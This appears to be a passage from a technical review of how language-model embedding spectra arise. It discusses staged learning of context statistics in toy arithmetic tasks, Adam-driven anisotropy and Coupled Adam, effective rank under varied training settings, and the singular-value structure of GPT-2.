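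A language model also has much less room for its features. The five factors need only a tenth of the main model's 120 dimensions. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens, so at most 768 two-valued features can each have a direction perpendicular to all the others. If a language has more features than that, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a few large singular values cannot correspond to all of them.

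## Small training runs: which structure the embeddings learn first

A finished embedding matrix doesn't show the order in which its structure appeared. The five-factor experiment gave a hint about that order, since models trained on noisy data learned the separate factors first and combinations of them later. Researchers can study the order more closely in smaller tasks, where they can calculate every relevant statistic of the data and save the embeddings throughout training. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) derives a general rule from such tasks, which is that a token's embedding first reflects which answers tend to go with that token, and only later how the answer depends on the surrounding tokens.

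### Statistics with and without context

In each task, the model receives a short sequence of tokens and predicts a label y, which in a language model is the next token. The order-0 statistic of a token a is P(y | a), the distribution of labels over sequences that contain a. The order-1 statistic is P(y, b | a), the joint distribution of the label and one other token b from the sequence. Each higher order adds another token from the sequence. Summing the order-1 statistic over b gives the order-0 statistic, so each order contains all the lower ones.

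Suppose that the task is to add two numbers from 1 to 4, with all pairs equally likely. The order-0 statistics are:

| Token | y = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The cosine similarity of two rows depends only on how far apart their numbers are. It is 0.75 for neighbours, 0.5 for numbers two apart and 0.25 for 1 and 4. With N numbers it is 1 − |a − b|/N, which describes a number line. After centring, the first principal component of such a table orders the numbers and holds about 61% of the variance when N is large. The second holds 15% and bends the line into an arch, as it did for the years.

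If the sum wraps around after the largest number, as hours do on a clock, every label is equally likely for every token. The order-0 statistics are therefore the same for every token, and only the order-1 statistics differ between numbers.

### Why the simpler statistics act first

The simplest model in the paper adds the embeddings of the input tokens, applies an activation function σ to each entry of the sum, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. Let $e_a$ be the embedding of token a, and $r_y$ the row of the unembedding matrix for label y. For two tokens and the activation $\sigma(z) = z + cz^2$, whose slope is $1 + 2cz$, the correct labels push $e_a$ in the direction

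$$\sum_y P(y \mid a)\, r_y \;+\; 2c\, e_a \odot \sum_y P(y \mid a)\, r_y \;+\; 2c \sum_{y,b} P(y, b \mid a)\; r_y \odot e_b ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first two terms contain the order-0 statistic and the last contains the order-1 statistic. (The model's own predictions push back, but at first they are nearly uniform and do little to separate the tokens.)

The order-1 term has an extra factor $e_b$, so it is small while the embeddings are small. Yao and colleagues draw the initial entries with a standard deviation of $d^{-\gamma}$, where γ = 0.5 is a common default and anything larger counts as small initialisation. At their width of $d = 128$, the entries of $e_b$ start with a typical size of about 0.09 for γ = 0.5 and 0.02 for γ = 0.8. Each further context token multiplies the term by another such factor.

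The suppression disappears as the embeddings grow. With an activation of degree K, the highest power eventually dominates, and its slope contains $(e_a + e_b)^{K-1}$. This expands into $2^{K-1}$ products, and only one leaves out $e_b$. All orders then have the same number of embedding factors, and the highest order has the most terms. This part of the argument assumes large embeddings and a K much greater than the sequence length, and it compares only the sizes of the terms.

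The word2vec theory explains learning in stages differently. In that theory, each mode grows at a rate set by its strength in the data. In these small training runs, a pattern would be learned later than an equally strong one because it involves more tokens.

This argument does not carry over directly to the main experiments, which used ReLU, because the slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 however small its input is. Shrinking the embeddings therefore does not shrink the context-dependent part of the push. The paper treats ReLU as a polynomial near zero, but the coefficients of that polynomial would have to grow as the embeddings shrink. The early dominance of order 0 in the ReLU runs may have another cause. While the embeddings are random, the context-dependent part varies like noise from token to token, and it can produce a pattern only after the embeddings have acquired some structure.

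### From a number line to odd and even

In the main addition run, the model trained on all 1,600 ordered pairs of the numbers 1 to 40. After 100 passes through the data, the embeddings formed a smooth number line, and the correlation between their pairwise similarities and those of the order-0 statistics was close to 1. This correlation later dropped substantially, and by pass 1,100 the embeddings of odd and even numbers had separated.

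The split is already present in the order-1 statistics. Adding the terms for even b and subtracting those for odd b, instead of adding them all, gives each token a new row. The cosine similarity of the rows for two numbers a and b is 1 − |a − b|/40 if both are odd or both are even, and minus that value otherwise, so consecutive numbers now have almost opposite rows.

These new rows differ from the order-0 rows only by flipped signs in alternate rows and columns, so the two tables have exactly the same singular values before centring. In the order-0 table, about two thirds of the total squared size lies along a direction that all the numbers share, and centring mostly removes it. In the table with flipped signs, the corresponding direction separates odd from even numbers, and centring barely changes it. A plot of the singular values before centring would therefore look the same for the number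 line and the odd-even split.

To measure the later alignment, Yao and colleagues searched for the weighting of context tokens that best matched the embeddings at each checkpoint. With these weights, the order-1 similarities fitted the embeddings well throughout training. This fit is weaker evidence than the fall in the order-0 correlation, because the search can adjust 40 weights, and setting them all to 1 gives the order-0 similarities. Yao and colleagues tested the weights on held-out pairs, but those pairs involved the same 40 numbers.

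The wrap-around version is a cleaner test because order 0 gives it no useful information. The embeddings first collapsed towards a single direction, and the model made no progress. Later they formed a ring in which each number was followed by the one 19 higher, so that 1, 20 and 39 were neighbours. This ring is a wave with 19 cycles over the 40 numbers, like the wave the months of the year formed with one cycle.

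In a further experiment, with numbers up to 20 and sums that wrapped at M, the model typically needed a few hundred passes to reach 95% accuracy. It needed thousands when M was 4, 5, 10 or 20, because these values divide 20 and so make the order-0 statistics identical. Another experiment used a pure power, $z^K$, as the activation and sequences of L numbers, which made all the statistics below order L − 1 useless. According to the gradient formula, the model can use order L − 1 only if K is at least L, and the models learned the task only in those cases. These results are strong evidence that the listed statistics control learning in such tasks, whatever explains their timing.

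With three tokens per sequence, the order-1 and order-2 similarities both rose quickly and stayed high. The embeddings therefore do not learn the higher orders one at a time, although the word "staircase" might suggest that they do.

### Ten seeds, different embeddings

Changing only the random seed gave visibly different embeddings for the same task. In ten runs each of ordinary and wrap-around addition, Yao and colleagues found the wave with more than ten cycles that best matched each final embedding table, and its number of cycles varied between seeds. For wrap-around addition, all the waves are equally strong in the order-1 statistics except the fastest, which only alternates, so almost nothing in the data favors one wave over another. The random starting values probably determine which wave grows.

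Repeated runs show that the data require a ring but don't determine its spacing. Someone who had only one of these finished models might conclude that the task requires steps of 19. The early collapse explains why learning was slow, but it can't be seen in a finished table.

### Comparing numbers without a number line

In the comparison task, the sequence contains two numbers from 1 to N and a symbol that asks for either the larger or the smaller. If one number is x and the other is different, the answer is x in half the cases, because one of the two equally likely symbols selects x and the other symbol selects the other number. If both numbers are x, the answer is always x. Together, these cases give

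$$P(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[y = x] + \tfrac{1}{2N},$$

where the bracket is 1 if y = x and 0 otherwise. The symbol for "larger" has the distribution $(2y-1)/N^2$, which rises with y, and the symbol for "smaller" has its mirror image.

Adding the three order-0 distributions is enough to find the answer. For the numbers 3 and 7 with N = 10, each number contributes a peak of 0.5 on top of a shared background of 0.1. The "larger" symbol adds 0.05 at 3 and 0.13 at 7, so 7 has the higher total (0.73 versus 0.65). The "smaller" symbol adds 0.15 at 3 and 0.07 at 7, so 3 has the higher total (0.75 versus 0.67).

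The distributions of any two different numbers have the same cosine similarity, 3/(N + 3). If the embeddings followed these distributions, 3 would be no closer to 4 than to 10, and the centred table of number embeddings would have N − 1 equal singular values. The two symbols and the unembedding matrix would store the order of the numbers. These results come from calculating what the statistics allow rather than from measuring a trained model. Still, the absence of a number line among number embeddings does not show that a model cannot compare numbers.

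### The same tasks with attention

In a transformer, attention determines how much each position contributes to a prediction. Yao and colleagues show that the same statistics enter the gradient, multiplied by attention weights. An attention-only model trained on the two addition tasks again showed order-0 structure at pass 100 and order-1 structure by pass 10,000.

In another task, the label depended on whether one number was odd or even, and the other seven numbers were irrelevant. Attention to the irrelevant tokens fell almost to zero, and their embeddings then hardly changed. Tokens with different meanings can therefore keep similar vectors because the model gives them so little attention.

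The attention-only model also learned clearly structured embeddings for wrap-around addition, but it didn't learn to add because it had no layer that could turn the structure into the answer. Structure in the embedding matrix is therefore evidence of what the training signal contained, and only indirect evidence of what the model can do.

### The role of small initialisation

The bound showing that higher orders start out weaker holds for any positive γ if the activation is a fixed polynomial with a linear term. A small initialisation makes this difference larger and the early stage cleaner. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) describes small initialisation as a common way to simplify the theory of training, and reports its use in realistic language models too.

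Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, compared several starting scales. Their two-layer transformer had to learn an addition rule for some tokens and memorise random answers for others. With γ = 0.8, it learned the rule much faster than the random answers. With γ = 0.3, it learned both at nearly the same rate, and its loss on unseen sums did not improve. The tokens with random answers all had the same label distribution, so order 0 could not separate them. The starting scale affects what a small model learns first, but the paper's curves show loss and accuracy, not the order in which the embeddings learn structure.

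Some alignment with order 0 remains at the usual scale. In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) trained 12-layer language models with γ = 0.5 on five parts of the Pile, a large text collection. Tokens with very similar embeddings tended to have similar next-token distributions, but the match was weaker for less similar pairs. In the mathematics data, "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" had similar embeddings because "\*" or ")" usually followed them. "/e" never occurred in those data, and its embedding was not similar to the others. They did not test whether higher orders came later.

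### Bracket languages and the tail of the spectrum

The arithmetic tasks show which patterns appear, but they don't show much about how the whole spectrum depends on the data. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, trained an eight-million-parameter transformer of width 256 on three artificial languages. Each language had 250 types of bracket, with separate tokens for opening and closing. In "nested", the last bracket opened must close first. In "flat", any open bracket may close next. "flat_shuffle" follows the same rule as "flat", but each group of 16 tokens uses only eight types of bracket.

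A few directions dominated the centred embeddings of all three models, and clustering found two groups, opening and closing brackets. The tail of the spectrum fell more slowly for flat than for nested. The flat_shuffle curve crossed the flat curve and came closer to the curve for a model trained on English. This ordering agrees with Budnikov and Yamshchikov's prediction that richer languages would need more dimensions, but the evidence comes only from plotted curves for three languages, with no measure of effective rank and no repeated seeds.

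To close a bracket correctly, a model has to distinguish all 250 types. The split between opening and closing brackets does not help with that, so the information about type must lie mostly in smaller directions. The researchers report another large direction, which runs from low to high type numbers. This is puzzling for nested and flat, because their rules choose types uniformly and renumbering the brackets would not change either language. Something other than the grammar probably produced that direction.

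They then fine-tuned the models on English children's stories, training only the input and output embeddings in the first stage. The English tokens did not split into "opening" and "closing" groups, so the models did not simply reuse the bracket categories. The first few directions still dominated, though the embeddings now contained more varied features.

With the other layers frozen, the model pretrained on flat_shuffle reached a loss of 2.4 on English, compared with 2.7 for flat and 2.8 for nested. Training on English from scratch gave 1.2. The flat_shuffle embeddings did not contain more information about simple word features. Linear classifiers and regressions that predicted part of speech, token frequency and the presence of a leading space averaged 0.70 for nested, 0.68 for both flat and flat_shuffle, and 0.84 for English from scratch. A slower decay in the spectrum therefore went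 with lower loss on English, but not with more information about the word features tested.

### From forty tokens to sixty thousand

Yao and colleagues also trained a language model with about 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, code and mathematics. They compared the embeddings of the 200 most frequent eligible tokens with the distributions of the tokens that follow them. The correlation rose quickly from nearly zero, peaked near the start of training, and declined to a stable level above zero. This is the pattern expected from the small runs for order 0.

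The evidence for order 1 is less clear. A weighting of context tokens, fitted to some of the 200 tokens, predicted similarities among the others with a low error for most of training. But the paper reports a correlation for order 0 and an error for order 1, so we cannot compare the two curves to tell when one overtook the other. A low error is also easy to achieve if most similarities are close to their average. The paper does not list γ among the settings for this run, and it has no matching run at another scale.

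The small tasks leave out two difficulties of natural text. First, they have at most a few dozen relevant tokens in 128 dimensions, so different patterns hardly compete for space, whereas the language model has 60,416 tokens in 1,024 dimensions. Second, their number tokens are equally common, unlike tokens in natural text. The gradient for a token's embedding is multiplied by the token's frequency, so under plain gradient descent rare tokens would still be at an early stage when common ones had reached a late stage. Adam-type optimisers reduce this difference but do not necessarily remove it. The 200 most frequent tokens, only 0.3% of the vocabulary, are the most likely to be ahead.

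## Controlled comparisons: optimiser, weight decay and batch size

Two models trained on the same text can predict it about equally well yet have very different singular values. The optimiser, weight decay and batch size all affect the spectrum, sometimes in ways that look like the effect of learned features. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one setting and hold the rest fixed. Most of these experiments examine either a separate unembedding matrix or a tied table, because the main mechanism acts at the output.

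### Token vectors in a narrow cone

Anisotropy is the crowding of token vectors in one direction, and it is usually measured by the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens. In 2019, Gao and colleagues found that the token vectors of trained language models crowd into a narrow cone away from the origin, which they attributed to rare tokens. At each position in the text, training pulls the correct token's vector towards the hidden state and pushes all the others away, so a rare token's vector is almost always pushed away.

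In 2021 Biś and colleagues showed that the cone is mostly a shift of the whole table. After the mean vector is subtracted from every row, the rows point almost evenly in all directions. If all rows have the same length, the average cosine equals the squared length of the mean divided by the squared length of a row. For example, if the mean is 0.8 times as long as each row, the average cosine is 0.64.

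In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of rare tokens by training a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text with the vectors of the rarest 20% of the vocabulary frozen at their random starting values. Isotropy, a score that is 1 when the vectors favour no direction, rose from 0.293 to 0.739 over the whole table, and from 0.426 to 0.840 for the most frequent tokens, whose vectors were trained as usual. Overall prediction error hardly changed, although the model became much worse at predicting the frozen tokens. The experiment is good evidence that updates to rare tokens drive the crowding, but it does not explain why pushes on rare tokens should outweigh pulls on common ones.

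### How Adam moves the mean

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trace the imbalance to the optimiser. Suppose that the model computes a hidden state h and gives token i the probability $p_i$. Let $y_i$ be 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's row of the output table is

$$g_i = (p_i - y_i)\,h .$$

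Both the $p_i$ and the $y_i$ add up to 1, so the gradients of all the tokens add up to zero. Plain gradient descent multiplies every row's gradient by the same learning rate before subtracting it, so individual rows move but their sum and mean stay the same. Adding momentum makes no difference, because momentum only combines past gradients that each sum to zero.

Adam breaks this balance. It keeps a running average $m_i$ of each token's gradient and a running average $v_i$ of the squared gradient, and updates the row by

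$$e_i \leftarrow e_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon},$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. The operations apply to each coordinate separately. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured $v_i$ during training and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency, with an average R² of 0.85. For the same average gradient, a token that is 100 times rarer therefore takes steps about 10 times as large.

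The result can be seen in an invented vocabulary of four tokens, where one token makes up 70% of the text and the other three make up 10% each. An untrained model gives every token a probability of 25%, so it underestimates the common token and overestimates the rare ones. If the hidden states have a nonzero average $\bar h$ that is unrelated to which token comes next, the average push on each token's embedding along $\bar h$ is the token's frequency minus 0.25.

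| Token | Frequency | Push under gradient descent | Push after division by √frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.7 | +0.45 | +0.54 |
| Rare (each of three) | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.47 |
| Sum over the vocabulary | 1 | 0 | −0.89 |

With gradient descent the four pushes cancel. With Adam's scaling they do not, and the whole table drifts away from the average hidden state.

The drift in this example would stop once the model had learned the token frequencies, which usually happens early. In the experiments it went on for much longer. Models with 125 million parameters had a mean of length 1.10 after a run of 5 billion tokens, 1.58 after 10 billion and 2.14 after 20 billion. The derivation shows that Adam allows the mean to move, but it doesn't explain why the mean keeps moving in the same direction.

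The zero-sum argument covers only gradients from the output. It applies fully to a separate unembedding matrix, and partly to a tied table, which also receives gradients from its use at the input. It does not apply to a separate embedding matrix.

### Coupled Adam

To test the explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk replaced each token's $v_i$ with the average over the vocabulary. The resulting optimiser, Coupled Adam, still adapts the overall step size, but all tokens share it, so output gradients no longer move the mean. They used it for the token vectors and trained the other layers with standard Adam. All the models had tied tables and no weight decay on the token vectors.

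In the following table, the relative mean is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of a row. Word similarity is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the cosines between word vectors and human ratings of how similar the words are.

| Parameters, training tokens | Relative mean, standard → coupled | Isotropy | Word similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.83 | 5 → 57 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
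| 1.3B, 26B | 0.45 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.96 | 53 → 66 | 2.433 → 2.448 |
| 1.3B, 105B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.40 → 0.82 | 52 → 67 | 2.278 → 2.277 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 55 → 66 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
| 2.6B, 210B | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 54 → 67 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

The first row averages three seeds and the others are single runs. Coupled Adam removed most of the shift in every case, which is strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling of each token causes the shift. The effect on loss was small and not always favourable. With Coupled Adam, the larger models had slightly worse loss on the shorter runs and almost the same loss on the longer ones.

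The jump in word similarity from 5 to 57 is harder to interpret. A long mean vector distorts cosines even when the differences between tokens are intact, as it did for "girl" and "rocks" in the six-token table. The experiment did not test a standard table with its mean subtracted, so the standard table may already have contained some of this similarity, hidden by its mean.

Isotropy has a similar weakness. For a direction c of length 1, the measure uses

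$$Z(c) = \sum_i e^{\,c\cdot e_i}$$

and divides the smallest value of Z among the table's right singular vectors by the largest. A mean of length m changes Z by a factor of about $e^m$ along its own direction and hardly at all along perpendicular ones, so isotropy should be roughly $e^{-m}$. For the first model in the table this gives 0.12, close to the measured 0.10, and it is within 0.05 of the measured value in all 13 settings with standard Adam. Isotropy in these runs is therefore mostly another way of reporting the length of the mean.

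Unlike the four measures of effective rank, isotropy also depends on the overall scale of the vectors. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk multiplied the shared $v$ by powers of two, from 32 down to 1/32, which raised the effective learning rate of the token vectors in steps. Isotropy fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the relative mean never exceeded 0.06, the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99, and word similarity stayed between 55 and 58. Models with almost the same performance can therefore be at opposite ends of the isotropy scale.

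Correcting the shift in the mean does not restore the nearly flat spectrum of random vectors, in which the smallest singular value is about 78% of the largest. After training on 20 billion tokens, this ratio was 0.3% with standard Adam, 1.7% with Coupled Adam and 7.4% when the token vectors were trained with gradient descent and momentum. The gradient descent model had a relative mean of only 0.02, so something other than the shift must have made its spectrum less flat. Possible causes include learned features and token frequency. Frequent tokens tended to have longer vectors in the models trained with gradient descent or Coupled Adam (correlations of 0.76 and 0.77), but shorter ones with standard Adam (−0.66).

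### A shift that leaves predictions unchanged

If a model has a separate unembedding matrix, the mean of that matrix's rows has no effect on the model's output probabilities. Subtracting the mean μ from every row lowers every token's score by the same amount, μ·h, where h is the final hidden state, and softmax depends only on differences between scores. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtract this mean after every training step, which leaves the probabilities, loss and gradients unchanged in exact arithmetic.

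The mean carries no information about which token comes next, but it affects numerical stability because computers round numbers and large scores lose more precision. Centring keeps the scores smaller, and it made training more stable at high learning rates. For models with 221 million parameters and separate tables, it reduced a measure of how much a badly chosen learning rate raises the loss from 0.412 to 0.061.

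Two untied unembedding matrices can have very different uncentred spectra and produce identical predictions, because subtracting the mean from an untied matrix leaves the predictions unchanged. With a tied table, subtracting the mean can change the predictions, because it also changes the vectors that enter the first layer.

### Anisotropy from the architecture

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that the transformer architecture itself causes anisotropy. They found high average cosines in models that read characters or bytes, which have no long tail of rare tokens. Every layer of every speech model they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Vision transformers varied, and most convolutional networks, which lack attention, were close to isotropic. Even an untrained transformer block made its inputs slightly more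 similar.

They also suggest a reason. In attention, each position computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of other positions. As a BERT-type model trained, its average query and average key drifted along the same or opposite directions. This makes the dot products between queries and keys larger, which lets attention focus sharply on a few positions.

This is convincing evidence that hidden states can become anisotropic without rare tokens. But it doesn't directly explain the shift in the embedding table, which Coupled Adam nearly removed without changing the architecture. The two explanations could also be connected, because in the four-token example the table drifts only if the hidden states have a nonzero average. Attention might help produce that average, which Adam would then turn into a shift of the output table.

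Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, propose a cause that acts early in training. They treat representations as points near a curved surface and argue that frequent tokens stay close to their average positions, where the surface looks flat. Gradients then mostly strengthen the few directions that lie along the surface. Consistent with the claim about frequent tokens, their embedding vectors moved less between later checkpoints in Pythia and SmolLM2 models, where movement correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of frequency. The correlation was −0.2 in one EuroBERT model and slightly positive in another. Adam's larger steps for rare tokens could also produce the negative correlations.

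They then found the main directions of the early activations in ten models and measured how much of the gradient lay along them. These directions usually received far more gradient per dimension than perpendicular directions, often at least ten times more. This fits their theory but would be expected without it, because a layer's gradient tends to be largest in the directions where its inputs vary most. A second test removed the main directions and measured the isotropy of what was left. It also supported the theory in most early layers, but the effects were weaker and sometimes reversed late in training.

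Bernas and colleagues also argue that anisotropy is not necessarily a defect, because concentrating representations in a few directions may help a large model generalise. The Coupled Adam results neither confirm nor refute this for hidden states, but they show that models can perform as well, or nearly as well, without the shift in the token table.

### Batch size and weight decay in 108 models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models in the style of OLMo on the Pile. The models came in six sizes, with widths from 64 to 768 and from 4 to 75 million parameters outside the token tables. For each size, the researchers varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate, final learning rate and number of training tokens in five separate comparisons. They count 18 variants per size, but only 14 of the settings are distinct because all five comparisons include the same baseline. They computed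 the entropy effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix as a percentage of the width.

Larger batches and stronger weight decay, over a range from 0.01 to 0.5, consistently gave a higher effective rank. The learning rate had little consistent effect. Models trained on more tokens also had a higher effective rank, but the batch size rose with the number of tokens, from 32 sequences for 8 billion tokens to 512 for 128 billion, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

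The batch-size comparison has its own confounder, the number of training steps. All the models saw 8 billion tokens, so those with batches of 32 sequences took about 122,000 steps and those with batches of 512 took about 7,600. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients of small batches and push the rows towards similar directions, but the greater number of steps could also have contributed to this result.

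In a simple model where every step pushes the table the same way along one direction and randomly along the others, the component along the first direction grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the others grow in proportion to the square root of that number. With 16 times as many steps, the steady component ends up four times larger relative to the rest. Weight decay limits this growth because it makes old updates fade. If the table shrinks by a fraction λ per step, pushes of size a build up to a/λ in the steady direction and about $a/\sqrt{2\lambda}$ in a random one. The ratio is $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$, so raising λ by a factor of 50 lowers it by a factor of about seven. The model ignores how the gradients respond to the weights, but the changes it predicts have the right sign for both settings.

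Effective rank was still not a good guide to performance. Among the 4-million-parameter models, those with a loss of about 6.5 had effective ranks from 10% to 80%. Across all 108 models, effective rank had a rank correlation of −0.70 with loss, which fell to −0.13 after the researchers controlled for the training settings. Effective rank may still matter, because the settings made it vary, so controlling for them also removes most of the variation that could have shown an effect.

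A high effective rank can be a sign of too little training. Some of the worst models had trained on few tokens with large batches, and an embedding table that has barely changed from its random initialisation still has an effective rank close to 100%.

### How much of the effective rank is the mean

Kulkarni and colleagues compute effective rank without subtracting the mean row, so the shared mean lowers their numbers. For three sizes they also report the average cosine, which we can use to estimate the reduction. The estimate assumes a table with no features, in which all rows have equal length, a shared mean accounts for the whole average cosine, and the rest is as flat as random noise.

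| Model and output table | Average cosine | Effective rank from a shared mean and noise | Measured effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M, separate | 0.91 | 54% | 49% |
| 4M, tied | 0.87 | 62% | 56% |
| 28M, separate | 0.79 | 79% | 74% |
| 28M, tied | 0.69 | 84% | 81% |
| 75M, separate | 0.66 | 88% | 85% |
| 75M, tied | 0.56 | 91% | 88% |

The estimates are only three to six points above the measured values, so a shared mean could account for roughly three quarters or more of the shortfall from 100% in every model. In the three models with separate tables, that mean has no effect on predictions. Average cosine fell as batch size or weight decay increased, so a shrinking mean may also explain much of the rise in effective rank in those comparisons. Recomputing the ranks after centring would test this.

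The same calculation helps explain why the training settings changed the effective rank less in wider models. An average cosine of 0.8 implies an effective rank of 70% at width 64 but 82% at width 768, because one large direction makes up a smaller share of the total when there are more small directions.

The separate unembedding matrices have higher average cosines than the tied tables. This supports the view that a table's output role causes the shift and its input role dilutes it. These measurements do not cover separate input tables.

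### Low rank and late loss of performance

The effective rank of the unembedding matrix attracted attention partly because the smaller Pythia models get worse near the end of training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found this decline in models with up to 410 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 160-million-parameter model scored 40.3% at its best checkpoint and 38.0% at its last. At about the time performance fell, the singular values of the unembedding matrix in the smallest models abruptly went from nearly equal to dominated by the largest one.

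They attribute the decline to the models' small width. An unembedding matrix of width d limits the table of scores for all tokens in all contexts to a rank of at most d, and natural text seems to need a higher rank. They built a table of next-token probabilities after every four-token context and found that 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the approximation error, but making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000. They also trained new output layers of limited rank on top of frozen models, and performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000.

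Kulkarni and colleagues tested this account by training their own 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the configuration of Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that attention and the feed-forward layer ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training while its effective rank dropped sharply, but their model showed neither change. Since the two models have the same width, a narrow output layer cannot be enough to cause the decline.

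In another run, on 8 billion tokens with small batches, the OLMo model's effective rank fell substantially but its loss did not rise. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that a low effective rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for the decline. The run is only moderate evidence that it is not sufficient, because Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens and the decline might have appeared with more training. The evidence that it is not necessary is weaker, because showing this would take a model that declined without losing rank, and the one model that declined also lost rank. The cause of the decline is still unknown. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel layers, and note that the largest singular value in Pythia-14M was much larger than in their own versions.

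The dispute is partly about two different quantities, the effective rank and the maximum rank that the width allows. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) varied only the maximum. They trained eight models with the same 4,096-wide transformer and about 2 billion parameters, but built each output layer as a product of two matrices, with rank limits from 32 to 4,096. Models with higher limits learned faster throughout. The model with the highest limit needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with the lowest limit reached after 11 billion.

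Godey and Artzi attribute much of this to how the output layer limits the training signal, not just to what the layer can express. The error signal has one number for each token in the vocabulary, but only its projection onto the output layer's d directions reaches the rest of the network. They tested an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol, so two dimensions are enough to represent the correct predictions. A model of width 576 learned the language easily with a small vocabulary but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate they tried.

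This is strong evidence that the maximum rank of the output layer affects learning, but not that a low effective rank does the same harm. A 4,096-wide matrix with one dominant singular value still has 4,096 directions through which error signals can pass, although the signal along each is scaled by its singular value.

### Comparing the effective ranks of two models

Changing the training data made little difference to effective rank in the experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues. Replacing the Pile with C4, a collection of web pages, raised the 28-million-parameter model's effective rank from 74.4% to 75.0%. Replacing the GeLU activation function with ReLU, another standard choice, raised it from 72.9% to 77.2%. The paper gives only one value for each case, so the smaller difference could easily be random variation between runs. If a new corpus barely changes effective rank, then effective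 rank is a poor measure of what a model has learned from its text.

A ten-point gap in rank between two finished models from different developers could come from width, weight tying, batch size, weight decay or the number of steps. It does not show that the model with the higher rank has learned more features or predicts better. A low rank also does not show that a model has organised its tokens into a few meaningful groups, because most of the drop may come from a mean shared across the token embeddings.

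A difference between two models is more informative when they share the same width and training settings, several seeds give consistent results, and the means have been subtracted. If only the data differ, the data probably caused the difference. For example, two runs might be identical except that one is trained on text without code. A lower centred rank in the run without code would suggest that code had added directions to the other run's embedding table. The tokens with large entries in the extra singular vectors should then be brackets, operators and indentation.

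## Finished models: the spectrum of GPT-2 and the frequency direction

Most published models have no matched run to compare them with, so researchers have to interpret a single finished embedding table. *How Does Attention Help?* does this for GPT-2 in an appendix. After subtracting the mean row, the paper finds about 10 to 30 singular values clearly above the rest, which quickly flatten into a bulk. It gives this rough range rather than a count of the values above a calculated edge of the bulk. Even 30 outliers would be only 4% of GPT-2's 768 directions, so how researchers interpret the table depends heavily on what the bulk contains.

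### A bulk fitted with its own covariance

The paper describes the table as "top-r plus isotropic noise", meaning a few signal directions plus noise that is equally large in every direction. Its evidence is a histogram of the bulk eigenvalues (the squared singular values divided by V), which closely matches a theoretical curve. But the curve comes from the generalised Marchenko–Pastur law, which allows unequal variances, rather than the ordinary law. The generalised law requires the covariance matrix of the table's rows, which the paper estimates from the table itself.

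This makes a good match almost inevitable. If τ stands for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix that goes into the law, and λ for the eigenvalues the law predicts for the table, then

$$\operatorname{var}(\lambda) = \operatorname{var}(\tau) + \frac{d}{V}\,\operatorname{mean}(\tau)^2 .$$

For GPT-2, d/V is only 0.015, so when the τ come from the table, the predicted histogram is the observed one slightly blurred. For example, if the standard deviation of the eigenvalues equals their mean, the prediction is less than 1% too wide. Nearly any table of this shape would therefore match its prediction. A real test of isotropic noise would use the ordinary law, which allows the largest singular value in the bulk to be only 1.28 times the smallest.

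Even a perfect fit to the ordinary law would not show that the bulk is noise. Suppose GPT-2 stored 768 independent properties of words, each in its own column as +1 or −1, and each property applied to a random half of the vocabulary. Every entry in the table would be meaningful, but the entries would also be independent, with mean zero and equal variance. The singular values would therefore lie between about 196 and 252, the same range the law predicts for noise.

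*On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* treats meaningful directions as noise in a similar way. Its proof replaces the tail of the spectrum, meaning all but the first r eigenvalues, with white noise of the same average size. According to the paper's introduction, this tail encodes fine-grained meaning. The replacement is harmless in the limit of infinite width, because both the original tail and the white noise shrink to zero. At GPT-2's width, with r = 30 and a decay exponent of 1.1, the largest eigenvalue in the original tail would still be 34 times the smallest.

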